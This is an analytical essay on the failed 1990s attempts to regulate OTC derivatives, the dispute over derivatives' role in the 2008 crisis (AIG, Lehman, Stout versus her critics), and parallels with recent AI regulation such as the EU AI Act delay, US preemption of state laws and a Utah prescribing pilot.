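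The document is cautious. The CFTC wrote that it had no preconceived result, that all existing exemptions still applied and that any new restriction would cover only future contracts. It was open to loosening the rules as well as tightening them. One of the four commissioners, Barbara Holum, dissented because she thought some of the questions concerned kinds of regulation unsuited to an OTC market.

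The Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC, Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, responded the same day. Their *Joint Statement* (1998) expressed "grave concerns", questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and said they were prepared to seek legislation. In June they sent Congress a bill to stop the CFTC from restricting swaps while a working group studied the market.

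John Hawke, a senior Treasury official, explained the legal problem to the House banking committee in July. The CFTC could regulate swaps only if they were futures or commodity options. But if they were futures, those linked to individual shares and corporate bonds would be illegal. The CFTC had no power to exempt them, and the losing side might refuse to pay. So the CFTC could unsettle existing contracts merely by implying that it had jurisdiction. Hawke added that business was already moving abroad. He based this on conversations with market participants, and gave the example of a software company that had chosen Britain for a new derivatives product.

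Levitt (1998), in *Testimony of Arthur Levitt, Chairman, U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, argued that Congress had given the CFTC the power to exempt swaps but not to regulate them. He also saw no convincing evidence that the market had changed enough since 1995 to need a new regime. The Federal Reserve Board had told Congress in June that "private market discipline" appeared to protect large traders quite effectively. Greenspan (1998), in *The regulation of OTC derivatives*, supported a standstill on new CFTC rules.

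Born answered these points in *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1998). Her staff had looked for signs of market disruption and found none, and nobody had given the CFTC evidence of any. She quoted a 1994 letter to Congress from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which consisted of the heads of the Treasury, Federal Reserve, SEC and CFTC and at the time included Greenspan and Levitt. In it, the group said that the CFTC could always reconsider its exemptions and attach new conditions. She also quoted Greenspan's remark on 7 May, the day of the joint statement, that the OTC market had grown in a period of unparalleled prosperity, that nobody would know how vulnerable it was until something tested it, and that this would eventually happen.

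Born was right on the narrow point that the CFTC could revise the 1993 exemption. The CFTC had written it, and the Working Group had accepted that the agency could change its terms. It is much less clear that the CFTC could have used that power to build a full system of regulation. Hawke was also right about the legal risk to existing contracts, although Congress could have removed that risk by declaring the contracts valid and leaving the question of regulation open.

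### Long-Term Capital Management and the moratorium

The CFTC (1998) had extended the deadline for comments to 13 October. Three weeks before the deadline, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) came close to collapse. LTCM was a large hedge fund, a private investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions, and two of its partners were Nobel laureates. It looked for pairs of similar assets with slightly different prices, bought the cheaper one, bet against the more expensive one and waited for the price gap to close.

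The gaps were tiny, so LTCM borrowed heavily to make trading on them worthwhile. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of its own capital and $125 billion of debt, so a fall of less than 4% in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital. It also held derivatives with a notional amount of more than $1 trillion. In August Russia defaulted on its domestic bonds, investors rushed into the safest assets, and the gaps widened instead of closing. LTCM lost $4.4 billion, about $3 billion of it on derivatives. On 23 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's main trading partners together, and 14 of them put in about $3.6 billion to take it over. Many of these firms did not know exactly how much they would have lost if the fund had failed.

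LTCM resembled the danger the GAO had described much more closely than Orange County did. Lockwood emphasises that Greenspan still told Congress that a fire sale which merely moves wealth between sophisticated traders should not concern a central bank. But in the same testimony he defended the New York Fed's role by arguing that a fire sale of LTCM's positions could have done wider harm. He thought banks should respond to that risk by lending to such funds more carefully. Corrigan, by then at Goldman Sachs, led a group of bankers who drew a similar lesson and addressed their recommendations to firms.

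In October, a few weeks after the rescue, Congress used a large spending law to impose a moratorium, lasting until 30 March 1999, on the CFTC proposing or issuing rules that restricted swaps. This was milder than the bill from Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, which would have restricted the CFTC until Congress next renewed the agency's funding authority, after fiscal year 2000. Born had already agreed in writing to take no action until the new year, so the moratorium probably mattered more as a signal than as a restraint. She left office in June 1999.

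The President's Working Group published two reports that year. In April, after studying LTCM, it recommended that large hedge funds disclose more about their risks, but Congress did not require them to. In November it reported on OTC derivatives at the request of the chairs of the two congressional agriculture committees. It found "no compelling evidence of problems involving bilateral swap arrangements" that would justify regulating them under the futures law. It advised Congress to exclude most swaps between large or professional parties from that law and to let regulated clearing houses handle them. Born's successor, William Rainer, and the other three agency heads all gave this advice. The Congressional Record (2001) contains their later letter supporting the Commodity Futures Modernization Act (CFMA), which put much of the advice into law.

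### Why the warnings lost

Lockwood's explanation is that regulators changed how they understood derivatives and risk. In the early 1990s, many thought of risk as something that could build up in the market as a whole and hurt the public. By the end of the decade, most thought of it as something that individual firms measured and managed, using derivatives as tools. On this view, a large loss showed that somebody had used the tools badly. Lockwood's account fits the reactions to Orange County and LTCM well, and it explains why officials agreed with the industry even when they had nothing to gain from it.

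Her account probably exaggerates how many minds changed. Breeden and Beese preferred a light touch from the start. The CFTC itself concluded in a 1993 study ordered by Congress that OTC derivatives needed no fundamental change in regulation. Born told Congress that derivatives served important economic functions, but she disagreed with Greenspan about whether private firms would contain the risks without a regulator watching. His side was already strong in 1992 and became stronger as the market grew without a disaster.

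Lobbying is another explanation, and the industry certainly lobbied. The Securities Industry Association, a trade body, flatly denied the CFTC's authority in a letter reproduced in SIFMA's *SIA Submits Comments to the CFTC on the CFTC's Concept Release* (2017). Several trade groups said in the *Industry Statement Supporting Legal Certainty Provisions of the Ewing Bill* that they had worked actively for legal certainty for many years. People also moved between regulators and the industry. Corrigan had become less worried about derivatives by 1994, when he testified as a Goldman Sachs executive. David Mullins left his post as vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve and became a partner in LTCM.

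Lobbying may not have changed the outcome, because Greenspan and his colleagues would probably have opposed Born anyway. The industry's influence is easier to see in the information officials used. Hawke got his evidence that business was leaving the country from dealers, who had an obvious interest in saying so. The voluntary framework of 1995 also gave Congress a reason to drop the GAO's main recommendation.

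Divisions between agencies explain part of what happened in 1998. Born complained that the Treasury, Federal Reserve and SEC wanted to take over the CFTC's authority and share it among themselves. She also pointed out that in March 1998 Rubin had declined, on behalf of the Working Group, to do a joint study of how dealers sold derivatives, on the grounds that each agency should decide its own role. Two months later he objected that the CFTC was acting alone. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the CFTC was asking about much more than sales, but they suggest that he objected to more than the procedure.

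When the agencies agreed in 1999, they recommended less oversight, which suggests that division between them had not been the main obstacle to it. Their quarrel over jurisdiction helps to explain why Born lost so quickly, and the belief that the market could regulate itself explains the policy that followed. Lobbying reinforced that belief and helped to turn it into a statute, but the public record does not show how much difference it made.

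### Which institutions could have acted?

Warnings continued after the CFMA. Warren Buffett called derivatives "financial weapons of mass destruction" in his letter to shareholders for 2002. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told a conference of central bankers that pay in finance encouraged managers to take hidden risks and copy one another. Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, spoke in 2007 about high borrowing and complacency.

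To stop a build-up, an early-warning body needs data that reveal the risk, a mandate that covers it, enough independence to say unwelcome things, and the power to act or make others act. No institution had all four between 1992 and 2007.

| Body | Data | Mandate | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC | Poor | Futures, with swaps in dispute | Protected by law, but politically isolated | Could revise its exemptions until Congress intervened |
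| Federal Reserve | Good on banks, patchy elsewhere | Bank safety and crisis lending | Strong | Strong over banks, informal over others |
| GAO | Good for one-off studies | Advising Congress | Strong | None |
| IMF | Limited | Global financial stability | Weak towards its largest members | None over the United States |
| Bank for International Settlements (BIS) | Good totals, no names | Serving central banks | Fairly strong | None |

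The CFTC came closest to acting, but it had little information about the market. It did not require dealers to report their OTC trades. Five of the six firms in the Derivatives Policy Group sent it quarterly reports that included their 20 largest exposures, but these gave each trading partner's industry and credit rating without its name. Born was trying to fill this gap when she asked about reporting. She also needed other agencies' help, because much of the market lay outside the CFTC's jurisdiction even on her own reading of the law.

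The Federal Reserve had the best combination of strengths. Its examiners could look inside banking groups, it could make them hold more capital against derivatives, and dealers outside its formal authority usually came when it called a meeting. In 2005 the New York Fed summoned 14 large dealers over a backlog of credit derivatives trades that nobody had confirmed in writing, and they cleared most of it within about a year. The Fed could have used the same influence in the 1990s to demand named reports of the largest exposures. It would have needed a new law to supervise insurers' derivatives companies, but Congress would have listened if Greenspan had asked for one. However, the Fed did not believe more regulation would help, and the four tests don't measure that.

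In 1994 the GAO correctly identified both the concentration among dealers and the gap in oversight of insurers. It had no stake in the market and was not competing with other agencies for jurisdiction. As an auditor, though, it could only make recommendations. Congress also ignored its suggestion to hold a hearing at least once a year on the stability of the financial system, which would have kept attention on the subject between crises.

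The IMF had a broad mandate to watch for trouble in the world economy. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office reviewed the Fund's work from 2004 to 2007 and found that the Fund had given few clear warnings. It had praised American financial innovation and recommended similar practices to other countries. The evaluators blamed "groupthink" and "intellectual capture", meaning that staff shared the assumptions of the officials they were supposed to assess, including that a major crisis in a large rich country was unlikely. Staff were uncomfortable challenging central banks that had more data and many more specialists. Departments did not combine what they knew, and staff saw little reward for dissent. Before the crisis, the United States had not agreed to the IMF's voluntary in-depth assessment of its financial sector.

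Rajan was the IMF's own chief economist, yet his warning did little to change its official message. Better data would have helped the IMF, but it would still have had to be willing to accept unwelcome findings. Even then, it could not have compelled American regulators to act.

The BIS was more willing to dissent. Crockett was its head when he gave his speech on system-wide risk, and from 2003 its economists warned publicly about booms in credit and asset prices. These warnings concerned debt more than derivatives, and many central bankers disagreed with them. The BIS published the best totals for the OTC market, but it could not tell from them which firms owed what to whom. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that meets at the BIS, wrote international capital standards, but according to *The Construction of Financial Authority* (Lockwood, 2017), it deferred to the derivatives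 industry on how to measure risk.

The President's Working Group could also have changed the outcome. When its four members agreed in November 1999, Congress enacted much of their advice within 14 months. If they had asked for the GAO's system of dealer regulation, they would have had a fair chance of getting at least part of it, though the industry would have fought them hard.

### What trade reports and clearing could have shown

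If the CFTC had required trade reports in 1998, regulators would have needed the counterparties' names to see how much any one hedge fund owed in total. For example, ten dealers might each have reported a $400 million claim on the same fund, which had only $1 billion of capital. Unless the reports named the fund, a regulator would have seen ten ordinary exposures and missed that one fund owed $4 billion.

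LTCM would have been harder to spot. Its dealers generally held collateral against what the fund owed them on any given day, so their current exposures looked small even when the fund was named. The danger came from the size of LTCM's positions, which it could not sell quickly without moving prices against itself. A regulator would have needed details of each trade and someone able to work out what would happen if the fund had to close them all at once.

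Reports in 1998 would also have revealed little about credit default swaps, because that market was still small. If the system had kept running as the market grew, named reports could have shown by the mid-2000s which firms had sold far more protection than they had bought. But they would not have shown whether the mortgages behind some of those contracts were sound. A regulator who trusted the credit ratings, as most people did, could have looked at an accurate list of positions and seen no reason to worry.

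A clearing house would have done more than a reporting system because it collects collateral as well as information, normally starting with a deposit on each new trade. LTCM could not have built such large positions with so little capital if it had paid these deposits on all its swaps. But a clearing house needs standard contracts with reliable prices, and the CFTC itself expected only "plain vanilla" swaps to qualify. Customised contracts on mortgage securities would probably not have been cleared. Clearing also concentrates risk in the clearing house, which then needs close supervision.

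In 1998 the CFTC's own exemption excluded cleared swaps. The London Clearing House had asked the agency for permission to clear swaps, and Born warned that the bill to stop her might force the CFTC to leave that request unanswered. The clearing house began clearing interest rate swaps between banks in 1999, but American law did not require clearing for any swap until after the crisis.

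## How much of the 2008 crisis did derivatives cause?

The warnings of the 1990s look prophetic only if derivatives did serious damage in 2008, which experts still dispute. They broadly agree on how the trouble started. American lenders had made many subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. Banks bundled these into mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from the borrowers' repayments. When house prices fell and more borrowers stopped paying, the securities lost value, and firms that held them found it hard to borrow. Experts disagree about whether derivatives turned this slump into a global panic.

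### Stout's case against the 2000 Act

Stout (2011), in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis*, blames the crisis above all on the Commodity Futures Modernization Act (CFMA). She argues that the Act drew speculators into the OTC market by letting them enforce their bets in court, and that the market grew as a result from $88 trillion in notional value at the end of 1999 to more than $670 trillion in 2008. In her account, losing bets then ruined or nearly ruined Bear Stearns, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and the insurer American International Group (AIG), and banks stopped lending to one another because any borrower might be hiding similar losses.

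Stout has no direct count of speculative contracts, but she infers that they dominated from the size of the market and who traded in it. In 2008 there were $67 trillion of credit default swaps and only $15 trillion of American corporate and asset-backed bonds, and she points out that nobody buys $1 million of fire insurance on a $250,000 house as a hedge. Most of the traders were hedge funds, banks and similar firms that traded for profit.

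Stout argues that mortgages alone were too small to explain the damage. Subprime mortgages in America totaled about $1.3 trillion in 2007, while households lost nearly $11 trillion of wealth in the crisis. Derivatives could account for the difference because any number of people can bet on the same mortgage. They had already threatened the financial system in 1998, through Long-Term Capital Management, and housing played no part then. Stout concludes that the Act was "both necessary and sufficient to explain" the crisis, though elsewhere she says more modestly that without it the crisis would have been smaller and might not have happened.

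The growth figures are weaker evidence than they look. Stout cites a 1994 estimate of $12.1 trillion for the OTC market in a footnote. By these figures, the market grew about sevenfold in the roughly five years before the Act and a little under eightfold in the eight years after it. The two estimates may not cover the same contracts, and Stout could reply that the 1993 swaps exemption started the growth. But that explanation would make the Act one step in a long process, while her thesis describes a sudden break. Credit default swaps fit her thesis better, rising from $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58.2 trillion three years later.

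The comparison with household wealth is also weak, because that wealth includes houses and shares, whose prices would have fallen in a severe recession even without derivatives.

### What the trillions measured

Stout's total for 2008 and the $683 trillion that Lockwood cites are both notional amounts, which overstate what was at stake. The contracts' gross market value was $20.3 trillion, about 3% of Lockwood's figure. That value was up from $3.2 trillion in 2000, so the market had grown by either measure.

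Notional totals also count the same risk several times. Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, gave an example in a reply printed with Stout's *Regulate OTC Derivatives by Deregulating Them* (2009), an earlier version of her argument. A bank buys protection on a $10 million loan from a dealer, who buys the same protection from a hedge fund. The statistics then show $20 million of swaps. If the bank later takes its profit by selling protection on the same loan through a dealer, the total rises to $40 million, though only one $10 million loan can default. Wallison also cited records for the 1,000 borrowers with the most swaps written on them, which showed $15.3 trillion of contracts before offsetting and $1.4 trillion after.

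The smaller figure assumes that everyone pays. If the hedge fund in Wallison's example fails, the dealer still owes the bank $10 million.

Craig Pirrong, a finance professor at the University of Houston, found a plain error in Stout's figures. The official total for credit default swaps at the end of 2008 was $41.9 trillion, but Stout gave $67 trillion, apparently by adding $25 trillion that the official total already included. She also compared swaps on borrowers worldwide with bonds from the United States alone. Stout nevertheless used the $67 trillion figure again in 2011.

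Pirrong's correction shows that the numbers don't prove her claim that most trading was speculative, but there was clearly plenty of speculation. Wallison himself had "no doubt" of it. Stulz (2009) reports in *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis* that the 23 American banking groups with credit default swaps in 2005 used only 2% of their positions to hedge loans. They held the rest as dealers, and may have been standing between two hedgers, two speculators or one of each.

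### How AIG ran out of cash

AIG is the best evidence that derivatives did serious harm. Tuckman's *In Defense of Derivatives* (2015), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, sets out the figures even though it argues the opposite. AIG had sold credit default swaps on $527 billion of debt. The trouble came from the $78 billion of these swaps that covered mortgage-based collateralised debt obligations (CDOs).

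A CDO pools debts, such as mortgage-backed securities, and divides the income into layers. The bottom layer takes the first losses. AIG mostly insured top layers, which rating agencies had graded AAA because losses would reach them only after wiping out every layer below.

AIG needed cash long before most of those losses could occur, because its customers could demand collateral when the insured securities fell in price. Suppose AIG had insured a $100 million layer and the market price dropped to $70 million. The customer could immediately ask for up to $30 million as security for a claim that might never fall due. Prices fell partly because people were defaulting on mortgages and partly because lenders would no longer finance purchases of such securities. AIG's credit rating was also falling, which made its customers more anxious for collateral.

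Between June and mid-September 2008, the collateral AIG had posted on these swaps rose from $13.2 billion to $22.4 billion, and its counterparties kept demanding more. On 16 September the government gave AIG an $85 billion credit line. Later loans and investments brought the total to $182.3 billion. AIG eventually repaid the government, and the Treasury reported an overall gain of $22.7 billion in 2012, so the $182.3 billion was public money at risk rather than a final loss.

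The $78 billion of swaps that did the damage were about 0.01 per cent of the whole OTC market's notional amount, so no one could have found the danger by watching the market's total size.

Tuckman stresses that AIG had problems besides derivatives. It lost $99 billion in 2008, including $29 billion from credit default swaps and $21 billion from lending out its insurers' securities for cash and investing the cash, largely in mortgage products. When the borrowers wanted their money back, the lending business drained AIG's cash much as the swaps did. Only $51.7 billion of the government's support, about 28%, went toward the derivatives. AIG's collapse therefore can't be blamed on swaps alone, but they were still a major cause.

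### Would AIG's failure have spread?

Wallison thought AIG's swaps did not make a government rescue necessary. If a seller of protection fails, the buyer has to replace the protection, perhaps at a higher price, but does not lose the value of the underlying loan unless the borrower defaults too. Goldman Sachs, which had $12.9 billion of protection from AIG, said its losses would have been negligible because it held collateral and had bought protection against AIG's own default. Tuckman cites estimates that AIG's default on its swaps would have cost large financial institutions between 1.3% and 7.6% of their capital.

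Pirrong defended the swaps on different grounds. AIG had taken on losses that its customers, mostly big banks, would otherwise have suffered, and he argued that without AIG the government would have had to rescue those banks directly. He relied on statements by the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, and the Federal Reserve chairman, Ben Bernanke, that the banks would have failed if AIG had not paid. Wallison and Tuckman also defend derivatives, but they think Paulson and Bernanke were wrong about this.

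Pirrong also challenged Stout's theory on legal grounds, arguing that most of AIG's customers were hedging securities they owned, so even the old courts would have enforced their contracts. Stout answered that AIG and Goldman had traded swaps on bonds that neither owned. Tuckman says that large banks appear to have used such protection heavily as a hedge, but that exact figures are not available.

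If Pirrong is right, making bets enforceable had little to do with AIG's collapse. But the CFMA also kept regulators away from swaps, and his argument doesn't address that. Jean Helwege, a finance professor who also replied to Stout, noted that AIG preferred to call its product a derivative rather than insurance, because selling insurance would have required more capital and brought closer scrutiny. The better argument against the CFMA is that it helped AIG take on large obligations with little in reserve.

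### The firms that failed first

Bear Stearns, the mortgage lenders Countrywide and IndyMac, the housing finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Lehman Brothers had all failed or needed a rescuer by the time the government rescued AIG. Tuckman attributes their losses to mortgages, mortgage securities and heavy borrowing. Bear Stearns had more than $30 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a fall of little more than 3% in the value of its assets could wipe out its capital. Because this kind of borrowing meant that a modest loss on mortgages could destroy a very large firm, it explains much of the gap that Stout attributes to derivatives.

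Stout claims in her shorter essay that credit default swaps caused the collapses of Bear Stearns and Lehman as well as AIG's. Her evidence for Bear Stearns and Lehman is little more than that Bear Stearns ran funds that speculated in both mortgage bonds and derivatives. Stulz concludes that credit default swaps did not cause the dramatic events of the crisis, and that the market for them worked well during much of the crisis's first year. According to Dunham (2010), in *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis (Digest Summary)*, Stulz attributes the crisis to falling property prices and too much borrowing.

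Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a derivative. Tuckman excludes mortgage-backed securities and ordinary CDOs because investors pay for them in full at the start, as they would for a bond. Under looser definitions that include them, derivatives caused far more of the losses.

Synthetic CDOs are derivatives under either definition. They contain credit default swaps instead of mortgage securities, so investors can bet on mortgages they don't own and that others may already have bet on. Stulz writes that investors wanted more exposure to subprime mortgages than the existing mortgages could provide, and synthetic CDOs met the demand. According to Tuckman, about $160 billion of them were outstanding in April 2008. That was 1.5% of the residential mortgage market by value, but perhaps 8% to 15% of the risk in residential mortgage securities.

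Tuckman argues that these bets did little harm to the system because big banks often used them as hedges while smaller, scattered investors took the losses. He admits that nobody has exact figures on who held which side, and that the chance to hedge encouraged some extra mortgage lending. So synthetic CDOs probably made the crisis worse, but ordinary mortgage investments caused most of the damage.

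### Two fears about Lehman

When Lehman went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, it had more than 900,000 OTC derivatives contracts, and its trading partners all had to replace them at once. They managed to, although prices swung wildly for days. As a dealer, Lehman had roughly as many customers on one side of the market as on the other, so their replacement trades could largely offset each other. Tuckman found that no trading partner failed because of its contracts with Lehman, and only two of the major ones mentioned such losses in later regulatory filings.

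Other firms had also sold protection against Lehman's default. Lehman's bonds were now worth less than 9 cents on the dollar, so the sellers owed over 91 cents for each dollar they had insured. People at the time believed there was $400 billion of this protection, which would have meant payments of $365.5 billion. When the contracts settled on 21 October, sellers paid only $6 billion to $8 billion by Tuckman's account, because most firms had both bought and sold protection. *Everything You Wanted to Know about Credit Default Swaps* puts the payments at $5.2 billion on $72 billion of contracts.

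Both accounts describe an orderly settlement, which is strong evidence against the idea that swaps on Lehman spread ruinous losses through the financial system. But their figures for how much protection existed differ more than fivefold. For five weeks in the worst of the panic, investors had to guess whether the payouts would total a few billion dollars or several hundred billion, and which firms would owe them.

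### A divided inquiry

The ten-member Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the causes of the crisis, concluded in January 2011 that OTC derivatives had "contributed significantly" to it. The commission said that credit default swaps encouraged investors to buy risky mortgage securities, that synthetic CDOs multiplied the losses, and that the many contracts between large firms added to the panic. It called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis".

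This claim is weaker than Stout's. The commission said the collapse of the housing bubble set off the crisis, and its prime example of official failure was the Federal Reserve's refusal to curb bad mortgage lending. It also rejected the excuse that regulators had lacked the power to act.

Only six of the ten members endorsed the report, and the four Republican appointees dissented. Hennessey notes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission op-ed* that Democratic leaders in Congress had appointed all six. One of the six, Brooksley Born, had tried to regulate derivatives in 1998, so she was judging a dispute she had taken part in.

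In their joint dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas list ten essential causes, including cheap credit from abroad, bad mortgages, faulty credit ratings and too little capital. Derivatives as such are not on the list. They say that derivatives unrelated to credit, which made up most of the market, played no meaningful part. In *Testimony before the House Committee on Financial Services*, Thomas (2011) said that each of the ten causes was necessary and that together they were sufficient, which contradicts Stout's claim that one statute was enough to cause the crisis.

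The three dissenters also asked how American rules could explain housing bubbles in Britain, Spain and Ireland, or bank failures in Germany and Iceland. This is a good objection to any theory built on an American statute, but a weaker one to the view that OTC derivatives contributed, because that market was international and AIG had run its swaps business from London. The objection also applies to the other dissent, in which Wallison blamed American housing policy.

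### What nobody could see

The two sides reach different conclusions but agree on some points. Hennessey and colleagues accept that some investors used synthetic CDOs to increase their bets on housing. Mercatus Center's *Credit Default Swaps and Regulatory Reform* denies that credit default swaps were a fundamental cause but grants that some banks and insurers made their losses worse by using them. Neither side defends AIG's decision to sell so much protection on one kind of risk.

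There is also good evidence that officials and traders did not know who owed what to whom. The Inquiry Commission found that a month before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created. Tuckman thinks officials' fears about these contracts were overblown, but that is also evidence of opacity, because with a full record of each firm's positions, officials could have checked whether Lehman's book was balanced and how little its insurers would owe.

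It is harder to show how much this ignorance added to the panic. AIG's rescue and a run on money market funds, which many savers considered as safe as bank deposits, came within days of Lehman's failure, so their effects are hard to separate. The commission based its conclusions on documents and testimony and did not estimate the effect of opacity alone. Firms were also secretive about their mortgage holdings, where most of the losses lay.

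## Are similar legal and market changes happening with AI?

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had issued the letters that let American banks deal in derivatives, and its acting head later warned that risks from AI might build up in the same way. In his speech *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, Hsu (2024) described how firms adopt a useful technology carefully at first, then compete for market share and put off the controls. The risks grow "undetected or unaddressed until there is an eventual reckoning". One of his examples was the backlog of unconfirmed derivatives trades that the New York Fed took up with dealers in 2005. Some dealers had held off fixing it because they feared that slower trading would lose them business.

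Hsu expected AI to go through the same stages as electronic trading. Computers first gave traders information, then helped them act faster, and finally placed the orders themselves. He wanted banks to decide in advance which controls they would need before each new stage, because competition makes it very hard to tell in the moment when to slow down.

Hsu was describing how firms behave, but Paech makes a similar comparison about law in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*. He thinks governments are repeating with AI the "tighten, then loosen" cycle familiar from finance. His article summarises *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 working paper he wrote with Cohen for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drawing on cases from the 2008 crisis and from digital finance, they found substantial parallels, but also reasons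 to expect the digital economy to be harder to regulate, such as faster change and more opaque systems.

Paech's cycle fits banking since 2008 better than it fits derivatives before then. From the late 1980s to 2005, nearly every change to American derivatives law loosened it, and the one serious attempt to tighten it failed. The record on AI so far is more mixed.

### Europe postpones its rules for high-risk AI

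The EU AI Act places some of its heaviest duties on companies that sell "high-risk" AI. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone systems in this category include AI for hiring, education, law enforcement, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices.

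The same law clarified an exemption for systems already on sale. A company that sells a loan-scoring system to one bank in November 2027 can go on selling it to other banks in 2029 or 2030 without meeting the duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine campaign groups, points out that this gives companies a reason to rush products out before the deadline. Paech adds that a longer delay lets more systems escape the rules. The advantage should fade for products that need frequent redesign, as many AI products do, but it could last for a system that customers are happy to keep unchanged.

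The exemption could be hard to reverse once systems have been sold under it, just as existing contracts made the American swaps exemption of 1993 hard to reverse. But the EU has at least set a date for its rules to begin, while the swaps exemption set none.

AI inside a product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component", and the EU has also narrowed that term. The new law excludes systems meant only for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or user assistance, unless their failure would endanger people. EDRi fears that companies will describe risky systems as efficiency tools. The OCC had also changed a definition when it stretched "the business of banking", but it did so by letter, whereas European legislators voted on a published text.

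After a public argument, the European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). According to Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities had also expressed concern about the delay and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties.

Even if these duties had taken effect on time, they would have done little about systemic risk in the financial sense. They deal with faults in each system, such as bias or poor accuracy, and do not require anyone to check how many banks use the same one. The high-risk list also leaves out trading. A smaller change may matter more to an early-warning body. A company that decides its system is not high-risk, even though the system is used in a high-risk area, must register it in a public database. EDRi reports that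 such companies no longer have to publish which EU countries they sell the system in or why they consider it exempt.

### Washington against the states

When Congress freed derivatives from most regulation in 2000, it also overrode state gambling laws. The Trump administration wants to override state AI laws and has begun without Congress. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, a memo from the Attorney General dated 9 January 2026, describes a unit set up to challenge such laws and quotes the president's complaint that they create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating the unit does not itself displace any state law. The Commerce Department first has to identify a law and refer it, and the Justice Department then has to act on it.

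Colorado, which passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, became the main test. The law covered AI used in important decisions about people. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case that month. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes officials who said the law forced companies to build diversity ideology into their products.

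On 14 May Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes as a set of transparency duties and consumer rights. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law does not require companies to assess the impact of their systems or run programmes to manage the risks, as the old one would have. The legislature passed the replacement within two weeks of its introduction, though LexBlog notes that about six months of consultation came first.

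Colorado's original law met federal opposition before it could have any effect, as the CFTC's questions about swaps did in 1998, but Colorado still ended up with a law and the CFTC did not. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises that law for exempting many industries and for not letting people sue companies that violate their rights.

Other states have continued to regulate AI, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that state regulation was increasing six months after the president had warned against it. In Congress, a bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block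 unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It is therefore a poor match for the 2000 Act, which removed both state and federal oversight. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that Congress was unlikely to pass anything significant on AI before the November elections.

### A dropped proposal, softer guidance and a staged pilot

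In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to remove conflicts of interest from software that predicts or steers what customers do. Critics said its definition of such software was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. Firms' existing duties to customers did not change, because the rule had never taken effect. The proposal resembles the GAO's 1994 advice on regulating derivatives dealers, which Congress never adopted, but it was more about how firms treat customers than about the stability of the financial system.

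Regulators can change guidance for banks more easily than they can change a rule. At the conference where Hsu spoke, the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, named guidance on model risk as an existing tool for dealing with AI, according to Brookings. Model risk is the danger that a bank will rely on a model that is wrong or that the bank has misunderstood. Hsu cited the 2011 version of the guidance, which regulators have since revised. In October 2025 the OCC also told community banks that it did not expect them to validate their models every year. Such changes need no vote in Congress and few people outside banking read them, so they are the nearest counterpart to the OCC's derivatives letters. But systemic crises don't usually start at small banks, and lighter checks on a simple lending model may be sensible.

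In medicine, *Becker's Hospital Review* reported in October 2026 that Utah had approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose from a short list of topical treatments. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

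The OCC expanded its permissions for derivatives in similar steps, and Utah could do the same by moving from prescription renewals to acne creams and then to stronger drugs. But Utah set out the stages of this pilot in advance, much as Hsu recommended, and the harm from a bad acne prescription will not spread through the health system. The pilot would matter for systemic risk only if many states approved the same AI for far more serious treatments.

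### Changes that need no new law

Some of the most important changes are happening even though the rules have stayed the same. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulation generally assumes a responsible human who understands the risks of an activity and can control them. An AI agent weakens both assumptions. The user sets a goal, but the agent chooses how to reach it, may bring in other AI systems to help, and can make payments or place orders itself. A bank using the agent may also know little about its flaws, because one company built the underlying model and another adapted it.

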